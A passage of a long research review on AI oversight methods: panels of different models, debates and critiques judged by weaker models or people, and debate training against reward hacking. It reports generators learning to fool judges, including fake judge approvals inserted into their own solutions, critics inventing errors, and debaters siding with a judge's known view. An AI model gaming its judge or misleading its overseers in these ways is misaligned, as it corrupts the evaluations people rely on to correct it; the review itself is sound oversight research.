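| Opposing sides | Text | 45.9% | 66.2% | 62.4% |
| Different methods | Text | 54.1% | 67.0% | 66.3% |
| Du's protocol | Images | 29.3% | 62.6% | 61.9% |
| Opposing sides | Images | 27.3% | 46.0% | 49.6% |
| Different methods | Images | 26.3% | 63.2% | 58.3% |

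The mixed panel won once, tied once and lost four times. The one win, in the fifth row, is doubtful because the paper elsewhere gives scores for single-model panels that differ from these by up to 5.8 points. Those scores would put the best single-model panel in that row at 49.5%, level with the mixed panel.

The results of the two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. In *M3MAD-Bench*, the mixed panel beats the average single-model panel, as calculated from the separate results for each model, by about 4 to 12 points in all six rows. By the measure that Zhang and colleagues used, *M3MAD-Bench* would therefore also count as a success for mixing. However, the 12-point gain comes from a group in which one model scored about 30% and the other two about 60%, and a panel in which two good members outvote a bad one will easily beat the average of the three.

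### Three baselines and three verdicts

Zhang and colleagues' results can support all three verdicts. On the seven benchmarks where voting is possible, the mixed version of Du's protocol averaged 80.0%. The average of the two single-model panels was 76.3%, the better of them scored 77.7%, and a vote over independent answers from GPT-4o-mini alone scored 80.4%. The mixed panel is therefore 3.7 points ahead, 2.3 points ahead or 0.4 points behind. (The vote again had the benefit of the step-by-step instruction.)

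The right baseline depends on what the user knows. A company that has tested both models on similar work would use the better one, so a mixed panel is worthwhile only if it beats that model. If nobody can tell in advance which model is better, as may happen when people can't check the answers, the average of the two is a reasonable baseline. Mixing then protects against choosing the wrong model. In either case, the company could instead spend the money on a vote among several answers from one model, so it should compare the panel with a vote of equal cost.

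None of these comparisons separates the benefit of using different models from the benefit of discussion. That would require a comparison with the same models voting without discussion.

### The same models with and without discussion

Ferreira and colleagues ran this comparison with 80 teams of three different models. Each team discussed the questions for three rounds. The same three models also gave three independent answers each and voted on the result. The discussions averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%. This difference of about one point is small but statistically reliable, and it was almost the same on a second set of questions. Weighting each vote by the model's accuracy increased voting's lead.

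Discussion did worst in the least varied teams. Teams with two copies of a stronger model and one of a weaker model scored 2.7 points lower with discussion than with a vote by the same members. Teams of five members drawn from four models did as well with discussion as without. Variety may make discussion more useful, but these larger teams were also more accurate to begin with, which left less room for a difference.

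A team's accuracy depended mainly on how strong its models were. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, teams of three middling ones 87.0% and teams of three weak ones 75.6%. After controlling for the models' ability, the researchers found no further benefit from drawing them from more model families. Some teams were less varied than they could have been, because the rules barred two models from the same team only if they shared both a developer and a generation. Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, for example, could be on the same team.

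In 19 cases, a weak or middling team that discussed the questions beat a single answer from its best member by at least ten points. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with discussion and 16.4 points with a vote. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from combining the models rather than from the debate. That seems right, but they compared each team with only one answer from its best member. Voting over nine answers from the same model added 7 or 8 points on the two knowledge tasks, so a good part of the teams' gains could come from collecting more answers rather than from using different models.

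Discussion also failed to help models grade other models' work. Laddha and colleagues, whose three-judge votes barely improved on the best judge, also had judges criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. No panel did as well as its strongest member alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 0.8 points lower than one copy alone. The best mixed panel scored 3.3 points lower than its strongest member, which appears from the scores to have been the same Qwen model. If so, that model did better discussing with copies of itself than with different but weaker models.

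These judges could see the reference answer, so they needed little knowledge of their own, and a partner with different knowledge had little to add. Laddha and colleagues also suggest that a verdict without reasons gives the other judges too little to examine, so a confident wrong verdict can spread unchallenged.

### What a different member changes

One result does suggest that mixing model families helps a panel resist shared mistakes. When a majority was wrong after the first round, Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. In the payroll example, a mixed panel would be more likely to end up with A's answer of 21.

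But the mixed teams combined strong and weak models, and the lone dissenter may simply have been the strongest member. In a team of three copies, all members have the same ability. A wrong majority among them also suggests that the question is hard for that model, so any copy is less likely to correct the answer. A cleaner test would keep two models fixed and compare two options for the third member that are equally accurate overall, one related to the first two models and one unrelated.

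In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before discussion to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed flat for three more rounds. On everyday knowledge, it declined. A single round of criticism therefore provides most of the benefit of a panel discussion and takes much less compute than several rounds.

Giving copies of one model different personalities is a poor substitute for using different models. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 eccentric characters, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, and chose the most varied trios for each model. These panels did worse than ordinary copies on several tasks. Trios with nearly identical characters did even worse, losing 7.3 points on everyday knowledge, so variety wasn't the cause. Playing any character seems to distract a small model from the question, though more capable models lost less. Changing how randomly each panel member chose its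 words made no measurable difference.

In Song's experiment, role instructions made one model's security reviews less alike. These instructions may have the same weakness, because reviews can differ more without getting better.

### When the answers can't be put to a vote

The strongest argument against discussion is that voting does as well for less money, but voting works only when answers either match or don't, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two correct payroll functions may have no lines in common, though their outputs can still be put to a vote, as in N-version programming. Legal opinions and research plans have no equivalent outputs to compare.

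Zhang and colleagues left programming out of their voting tests for this reason. The mixed version of Du's protocol solved 75.8% of the problems in one programming benchmark, compared with 68.1% for GPT-4o-mini panels. On the other benchmark, it solved 54.7%, compared with 56.9% for the GPT-4o-mini panels. GPT-4o-mini did better than the mixed panel on both when it answered each problem once with the step-by-step instruction, solving 78.0% and 62.3%. So even where voting isn't available, a better prompt may help more than a panel.

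Ferreira and colleagues also had panels of copies write short biographies of computer scientists, and other models checked each claim against a reference article. Of the claims the article could confirm or contradict, 55.6% were correct after discussion, compared with 54.6% for a model working alone. Nine independent biographies scored 64.6%, but this is hard to interpret. Biographies written separately should be about as accurate, on average, as one, so the extra ten points must come mostly from the way the researchers pooled the claims.

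The models in all these experiments are either small or well behind the current frontier. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the best models make so few mistakes on these benchmarks that a panel could hardly improve on them. Better models might be better at recognising a good argument from a minority, but these studies offer only weak and conflicting evidence on this. Llama 4 Scout, the largest model that Ferreira and colleagues tested, did better in panels with varied characters than in a vote over independent answers, scoring 87% against 83% on academic subjects and 91% against 89% on everyday knowledge. But this is only one model, with 100 questions per task. In a preliminary test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, ten copies of Qwen2.5-32B agreed more on the mathematics problems after discussion than when they revised alone (96.5% against 79.3%), but were less accurate (58.6%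 against 63.0%).

For someone supervising the panel, losing the disagreement may matter more than losing a few points of accuracy, because discussion can remove this sign of an error without correcting the error. On the hard academic questions, agreement among the ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B was 90.1% after discussion, but the panel was right only 60.7% of the time. When the copies revised their answers alone, they agreed less (81.7%) and were right more often (66.7%). The first-round answers can be kept without extra work. In the payroll panel, they would show that A had answered 21, even if A later changed its answer because of B and C's arguments.

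## Debates and critiques presented to a weaker judge

A judged debate, unlike a panel's discussion, has to help someone outside it, usually a judge less capable than the debating models. It succeeds if the judge then approves fewer wrong answers or rejects fewer right ones. Results differ across experiments on how often that happens, and much of the difference is due to what the judge could see.

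### Why hidden information matters

Several early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of questions about long stories. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer them. But in 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate improved the verdicts of both human and AI judges, in an experiment where the debaters could read and quote the story but the judge couldn't see it. In the same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Debate had a smaller advantage on these tasks over consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge the question directly.

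If a judge has to decide whether a payroll function handles Saturday holidays but can't open the code, a debater can supply the missing fact by quoting the line that subtracts every public holiday. If the judge already has the code, the quotation adds no information, and the debater has to help the judge reason about the code. Most code review is like the second case, because reviewers can open the code but lack the time or skill to understand it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrank when judges could read the story, which suggests that the debaters had helped partly by finding relevant passages.

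How debate compares with consultancy also depends on who chooses the consultant's answer. Many experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it was right only 50% of the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, the same judge is right 75% of the time. Fabien Roger proposed this version in 2024 and called it *open consultancy*. It is a fairer test of debate because real models usually argue for answers they chose themselves.

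### Five pairs of debaters and judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares debate with open consultancy when nothing is hidden from the judge. In debate, the generator solves a problem and defends its solution. The critic agrees or disagrees with the solution and explains why, and neither model has to argue for a position it rejects. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and marks the solution correct or incorrect. Consultancy is the same but without the critic. The comparison uses 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one.

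The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for the verdict "incorrect". If 75 out of 100 solutions are right and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 75%, but its macro-F1 is 43%, the average of 86% for "correct" and 0% for "incorrect".

| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Generator solves | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
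|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two differences could be due to chance. But about half of the first gain came from a weak baseline. The judge was instructed to distrust the generator's defence and work through a test of its own. Without these instructions, the Qwen judge scored 8 points higher in consultancy and hardly any higher in debate, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. The researchers didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler instructions, so those gains may be too high as well.

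Compared with consultancy, debate mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The next table shows the share of wrong solutions each judge and critic approved, calculated from the paper's error counts. The consultancy figures are approximate because they sometimes cover a slightly different set of solutions.

| Generator and critic | Judge in consultancy | Judge in debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
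| Qwen3.5-122B | 61% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 47% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 38% | 43% | 37% |

The three judges that improved did so without rejecting more right solutions. When Opus 4.5 judged solutions without reading any arguments, it approved about 41% of the wrong ones, fewer than in debate, but it also rejected about a third of the right ones, compared with about 1% in debate. So relative to judging without arguments, debate made Opus 4.5 more likely to approve right solutions and, to a smaller extent, wrong ones.

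### A better critic and a judge that checks

The researchers explain the split between the pairings by two conditions. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The debater models in all five pairings were better at judging solutions than at producing them, but only three pairings gained, so it isn't enough for checking to be easier than solving. In those three, the critic was also clearly better than the judge, and judges who read the critique scored within 3 points of the critic. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so those judges had almost nothing to gain from the critiques.

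The other condition is that the judge checks the critique instead of taking the critic's word for it. One programming problem asked for a tree (a branching structure of linked points) with a given number of points and a given total of branch sizes. The generator's code accepted totals that no tree can have. A judge shown only the code ran the problem's sample inputs and approved it. In the debate, the critic argued that a tree with $n$ points has a total of at least $2n-1$. The judge rederived this minimum, applied it to a new case with three points and a total of 3, found that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the code.

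The gpt-oss judge did much worse with an equally useful critique. Its critic pointed out that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge replied, incorrectly, that the program had a special case for 0, and approved it with 99% confidence.

The researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judges had done any checking of their own. When their verdicts were correct, the gpt-oss judge had checked 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate, and the smallest Qwen judge 67% and 53%. The other three judges had checked at least 88% of the time in both. Nobody compared Claude's labels with human ones, and some of the transcripts came from another Claude model. Still, a reviewer that was generally lenient or strict wouldn't produce a drop between consultancy and debate as large as the one for gpt-oss.

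The two conditions either both held or both failed in each of the five pairings, so the results don't show how much each contributes. A judge that copied a better critic's verdicts without checking any of them would also have scored well. Checking matters more if the critic might be dishonest, but every critic in this experiment argued for what it had concluded, so the experiment didn't test that case.

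The result also depends on a reliable answer key. In earlier experiments by the same researchers on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges approved 90% of the solutions marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous task descriptions. For example, one task required an inclusive range of dates, but its test was written for one day fewer, so solutions that followed the description failed. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not repeat the debates on the corrected tasks and ran the later experiments on other benchmarks instead.

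### One critique is enough

Debate theory relies on the exchange of arguments, but in these experiments the replies rarely changed the judge's verdict. For the three pairings that gained, the judge gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of solutions whether it read the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. The researchers estimated that stopping after the critique cost between one quarter and one half as much per problem as running the full debate.

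On programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same gain. The researchers had two copies of the generator each solve the problem and defend its own solution. The larger Qwen judge did no better with two consultants than with one, and the smallest one did significantly worse. So, at least on these problems, the gain from the critic doesn't come merely from giving the judge more text to read.

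The critics most often erred by approving wrong solutions, but they also invented faults. On programming problems, they wrongly rejected between 4% and 16% of the correct solutions, often after simulating the code incorrectly. In one case, a critic left out a step that updates a counter, concluded that the program failed, and repeated the simulation after the generator pointed out the missing step. On the puzzles, critics wrongly rejected at most 3% of the correct solutions, perhaps because anyone can test a false rule against the example grids. A judge who can run code could dismiss many of the false objections to programs.

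### The critic was a copy of the generator

In all five pairings the same model played both generator and critic, and the judge came from the same developer, so different training can't explain any of the gains. The critic was useful because it had a different task from the generator and was better at it than the judge.

Another test confirms that the gap between critic and judge matters. The researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, so one model played all three parts. With the original instructions, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate scores hardly changed, while consultancy scores rose from 69.2% to 80.5% because the new judge could find most of the errors without help. A single critique still added 4.6 points over reading the solution alone. Even a critic with the same training as the judge can help a little, possibly just because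 the solution gets a second look.

### What debate does for human judges

Scalable oversight is ultimately meant to help human judges, who often lack facts that a model knows. Carro and colleagues had people choose between two statements about a scientific or technical development. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. According to one statement, the policy restricted an existing market, and according to the other, it only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for their assigned sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person answered before and after reading the debate.

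The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. In the consultancy condition, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point rise probably overstates the effect of debate. Judging from the percentages, 38 of the 92 people in the debate condition were right at first. That is fewer than guessing would produce, so some of them would have improved simply by guessing again. Afterwards 53 were right, which isn't clearly better than chance. But two other groups read the same kind of debate before going on to a discussion. Across all three groups, about 324 people, the share who were right rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is well above chance. Debate therefore seems to have helped by roughly 10 points.

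This task is more like the experiments with hidden stories than like code review, because a debater can tell people a fact they did not know. The statements were simple, and no domain expert verified them. The result therefore gives little reason to expect the same gain when a person has to follow a long chain of reasoning.

People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. After reading a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The majority vote among people who read the same debate was right 43.1% of the time before they read it and 62.5% afterwards.

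### AI judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to AI judges, with mixed results:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the sharp decline of Gemma, a very small model, are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.068). Its accuracy fell by a similar amount after consultancy, and that drop is significant.

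Most of these judges already knew most of the facts, so they could learn little from a debate, and one side always argued for a falsehood. Sonnet was the only judge made by the debaters' developer, but a preference for Claude's writing can't explain its decline, because Claude wrote both sides. Carro and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's ability may be too close to the debaters', while the small models are too weak to evaluate the arguments. They didn't vary the gap in ability directly, and they call this explanation tentative.

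To give the judges something to learn, the researchers instructed each judge model to hold a true or false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but did little for Sonnet, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. But pretending to hold a false belief isn't the same as actually holding it. The researchers told each model to argue from its assigned viewpoint and also to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough, so part of the result may reflect how each model balanced those instructions.

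### Mixed and uniform panels of judges

Panels of these instructed judges also read the debates and discussed them before giving final verdicts. Uniform panels used only Claude Sonnet 4, while mixed panels drew their judges from five models by three developers. With seven judges, discussion raised individual accuracy in mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% and lowered it in uniform panels from 50.9% to 48.1%. The decline in the uniform panels could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of panel is too large for that. With three judges, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

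Judges in the minority were also less likely to abandon a right answer, and more likely to abandon a wrong one, in mixed panels than in uniform panels. In uniform panels of seven, they abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. This fits Ferreira and colleagues' finding that panels of different models overturn a wrong majority more often.

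It is too early to credit the mixed panels' results to different training. These panels started out more accurate, and they included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which had most readily corrected an assigned false belief when judging alone. Unlike judges in uniform panels, those in mixed panels also had different invented personalities, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the personalities from that of the models. They also didn't test a mixed panel that voted without discussion, though voting without discussion is often the stronger method. In uniform panels, voting did better than a discussion that had to end in agreement, and enlarging the panel from three judges to seven didn't help.

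### How presentation sways human judges

Debate also assumes that a good argument for the truth will usually beat a good argument for a falsehood. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily presentation can undermine this assumption. Two models accused different suspects in a short detective story, and 369 people each read one debate and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: an early framing meant to stick in the reader's mind, a logical fallacy, unnecessary jargon, or greater length. The trick sometimes favored the model accusing the true culprit and sometimes the other model.

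On average, the tricks increased a side's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four tricks had similar estimated effects, from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Length had the largest estimated effect, but the longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so readers may have been responding to that reason rather than to the length.

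Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the trick and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore apply to rhetoric already selected for its effect. That isn't unrealistic, since training a model to win debates would select rhetoric in a similar way, but the figure gives little evidence of how often models use such rhetoric without such selection.

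Readers were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap may come from an advantage to speaking first or from differences between the experiment's four stories. The truthful side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first two may have been easier. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), tested moral and other subjective questions and found the opposite bias. The AI judge favored the second debater when that debater could read and answer the first one's latest argument. Having both sides write at the same time removes this extra chance to reply.

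The same experiment gives some support to the idea that lying is harder. Models were more persuasive when they defended a position they had consistently chosen beforehand than when they argued against it. However, when the researchers described a judge with the opposite view and let the model pick a side, it tended to pick the judge's side. This is a risk in any format where the critic chooses its own position and knows what the judge expects to hear.

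In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the 30% of readers who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Readers who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Neither comparison proves that pointing out rhetoric or evidence would help, since more careful readers may be better both at noticing these things and at choosing correctly. Still, a critic that names an input on which the payroll function fails gives the judge something closer to physical evidence than a general argument does.

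### Assistance that leaves people deferring

A person who can't evaluate an answer may just trust the model. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. On general-knowledge questions, people who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot than those who got it wrong. People may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. This strategy would let the pair outperform either one alone without anyone catching the chatbot in an error. As models improve, people will know better than the model on fewer questions, and the strategy will provide almost no oversight.

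In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of difficult two-choice questions correctly, while people who could question it answered 69% correctly. People who also read a short argument for each choice reached 73%, and the difference between their accuracy and the model's was not statistically significant.

In the main experiment, people had more time and better tools. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers for 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. Everyone read an answer by GPT-4 and could check it online. Half also received research questions from GPT-4 that were meant to help them test its claims, but these gave them no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones, so the added confidence can't be an effect of GPT-4's help.

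Recchia and colleagues stress that these were simple forms of help, not full debates, and both models are long out of date. But the results show why experimenters should compare any protocol with simply deferring to the model. The model that wrote the answers also wrote the research questions. If GPT-4's answer was wrong because of an error about a legal rule, its questions may not have covered that rule. A differently trained assistant might have produced questions that did, but the experiment didn't include one.

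### Which difference matters more

A critique seems to help only when the critic is more capable than the judge. Debate worked when the generator and critic had the same training, but it stopped working when the critic was no better than the judge at evaluating solutions. A company choosing a critic should therefore look first for one that outperforms the intended judge on similar work, even if it comes from the generator's own model family. A differently trained critic without that advantage would probably help the judge little.

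Once the critic is good enough, how much it differs from the generator may limit how well the judge can do. The judges that benefited mostly adopted their critic's mistakes. As a critic, Claude Opus 4.6 approved 51% of the wrong puzzle solutions from another copy of itself, and the judge approved 47%. In the transcripts that Claude reviewed, at least 85% of the critics' wrong approvals followed the generator's framing, for example by checking a grid against the generator's rule without looking for a different one. A critic from another family might have started from a different rule, or might have been just as likely to accept the same wrong one.

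Adding a second critic could help the judge considerably. Suppose two equally good critics each approve half of the wrong solutions, and their misses are correlated at 0.31, as Claude's and GPT-5.4's were in Song's experiment. Both would approve about a third of the wrong solutions, so the judge would see at least one objection to about two thirds of them, compared with half if there were only one critic. But Song measured that correlation on planted errors in a different kind of work, and the second critic would also raise false objections that the judge would have to sort out.

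None of these experiments runs the direct test, which would keep the generator and judge fixed and compare a copy of the generator as critic with an equally accurate critic from another developer. The choice of critic probably matters most when the judge is much weaker than the critic. A judge who can check the critique may catch an error that the generator and critic share, but a judge who can't follow the argument has to rely on the critic and won't learn of such an error.

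## Training a model against its own critic

A developer can use an AI judge's verdicts to train the generator as well as to accept or reject individual answers. This method is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). The generator makes many attempts, the judge scores each one, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score highly more likely. The judge can score work that has no answer key, such as an essay or a research plan.

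Training against a judge also makes its mistakes more harmful. When a company uses a judge for a single review of its payroll functions, the judge might approve 5% of the faulty ones. But a generator that trains against the same judge for thousands of rounds can learn what the approved faulty functions have in common and write all its functions that way.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, but most experiments since, including those in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, have used models not trained to debate. In an early exception, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small Llama 3 model to win debates against itself about stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, couldn't read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a lone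 consultant to persuade the judge produced no such rise. But showing the judge two consultants' arguments side by side closed most of the gap with debate, so hearing both sides seems to have mattered more than the debaters' replies to each other. The researchers assigned each debater its side, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate improves the answers a generator chooses for itself.

### One model in two roles

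Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested that directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems with known answers, which they used to measure progress but kept out of the debate training. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. Alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The generator started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

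Each round of training works like this:

1. The model, acting as generator, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as critic. It reads the solution but not the private reasoning, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward, $r$, is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is $1-r$. If six of the eight votes go to the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
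5. Training adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded responses more likely.

The system trains the solver by sampling several solutions to the same problem and comparing their rewards. It trains the critic by sampling several critiques of the same solution. Roughly half of each batch goes to each role.

The generator and critic share all their weights, so both have had the same pretraining and fine-tuning on the same data. Any benefit from adding the critic therefore has to come from their opposed rewards. The judge is a different model from the same family.

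In a post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that a developer would discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defense attorney, who makes the best available case whether or not it is true. On this view, a critic may even lie, as long as the generator's answers improve.

### Higher reward, worse answers

Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

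$$\text{MCC} = (t - f)\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{s(1-s)}}$$

As in the formula for verifier gain, $A$ is the generator's accuracy, and $t$ and $f$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge approves. The share of all answers it approves is $s$. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose a generator gets 60 out of 100 answers right, and the judge approves 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.62. The generator then learns to make its wrong answers more persuasive, and the judge approves 30 of them, along with the same 54 right ones. The approval rate has risen from 66% to 84%, so the training appears to be working. But the generator still gets only 60 answers right, and the MCC has fallen to 0.20.

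Much the same happened when Kenton and colleagues trained the generator without a critic, except that accuracy also fell after an early peak. The generator had learned to write fake reviews of its own work. About 90% of its solutions contained commentary written as if by the judge or an opponent by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60% of the way through.

In one problem, nine letters arrive one by one on top of a secretary's pile, and the eighth has been typed by lunch. The task was to count the possible orders for typing the letters left after lunch. The generator assumed that letter 9 would always come next and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 could arrive later in the afternoon or be finished before lunch. The generator also wrote in its solution that the opponent couldn't find any flaws and that the judge found the logic good. The real judge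 repeated the argument and approved it. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The fake reviews did not appear. In one case, the generator claimed to have found the minimum value of an expression in three positive numbers. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that no three positive numbers produce that value, and the judge rejected the solution.

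The generator's peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. When the researchers used the true answers as the reward, it reached 77.3%. That is the most a perfect judge could be expected to achieve, so they calculated how much of the gap debate had closed:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

The 45% is uncertain because the 77.3% comes from a single training run. If the true figure were one point higher, debate would have closed 37% of the gap, and if it were one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

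They consider the two points less important than stability. Finding the peak requires an answer key, which research plans don't have. Someone training a model on them can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall, so a method that reaches its best level and stays there is more useful than one with a brief, higher peak.

Slower learning may explain some of that stability. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters for debate, to keep the two roles in balance, and only half of each batch trained the generator. A generator that learns more slowly also takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seed, so they can't isolate the effect of slower training. But both roles seem to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through, when later versions no longer consistently beat earlier ones. Accuracy then held for the rest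 of the run, which is some evidence that slower learning wasn't the only reason for the stability.

### The judge

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the generator quickly learned to fool this judge. A critique slowed this down, and letting the generator reply to the critique slowed it further. With that reply, the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests, the normal judge gained nothing from a reply. Replies may have mattered so little in the debates between untrained models because those judges, too, could already check a critique for themselves.

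In the exchanges with the weakened judge, the critic bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the generator replied in capital letters. The judge still made better decisions with the generator's rebuttal than without it.

If the critic and generator share weaknesses, a judge from another model family might seem a useful safeguard. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) provides some evidence on this, although its experiments did not include a critic. The table shows the results of training a very small Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics against three frozen judges of similar size. The model started at 33% accuracy, and each judge's threshold was set to approve 80% of correct answers at the start.

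| Judge | Ranks a right answer above a wrong one, at the start | Wrong answers approved at the start | Wrong answers approved late in training | Generator's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.5% | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 82.9% | 27% | 89% | 21% |

The judge from the generator's own family held up best, but it was also the best at telling right answers from wrong ones before training began, which may explain the result. Even this judge approved a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

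Wang found that less able judges ended up being fooled more across 12 pairings of generator and judge. This suggests that the judge's ability matters more than the gap between judge and generator, which Kenton and colleagues had emphasised. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two effects, and in almost all of them the judge was at least as large as the generator.

### Telling the models to mislead

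In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the generator to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. It complied at first, though sometimes clumsily, writing remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode the instruction because correct solutions received more reward, and peak accuracy recovered to about its usual level. The same happened without a critic, but the judge stayed more reliable with one.

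With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead. It invented arithmetic errors, and training did not stop this, because an invented error that convinces the judge earns as much reward as a real one. The generator still became about as accurate as in ordinary debate. This was a mild test, as the researchers say, because training overrode an instruction that kept the model from earning a higher reward. A model with a goal of its own might learn to earn the reward while keeping the goal.

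### A critic that wins too often

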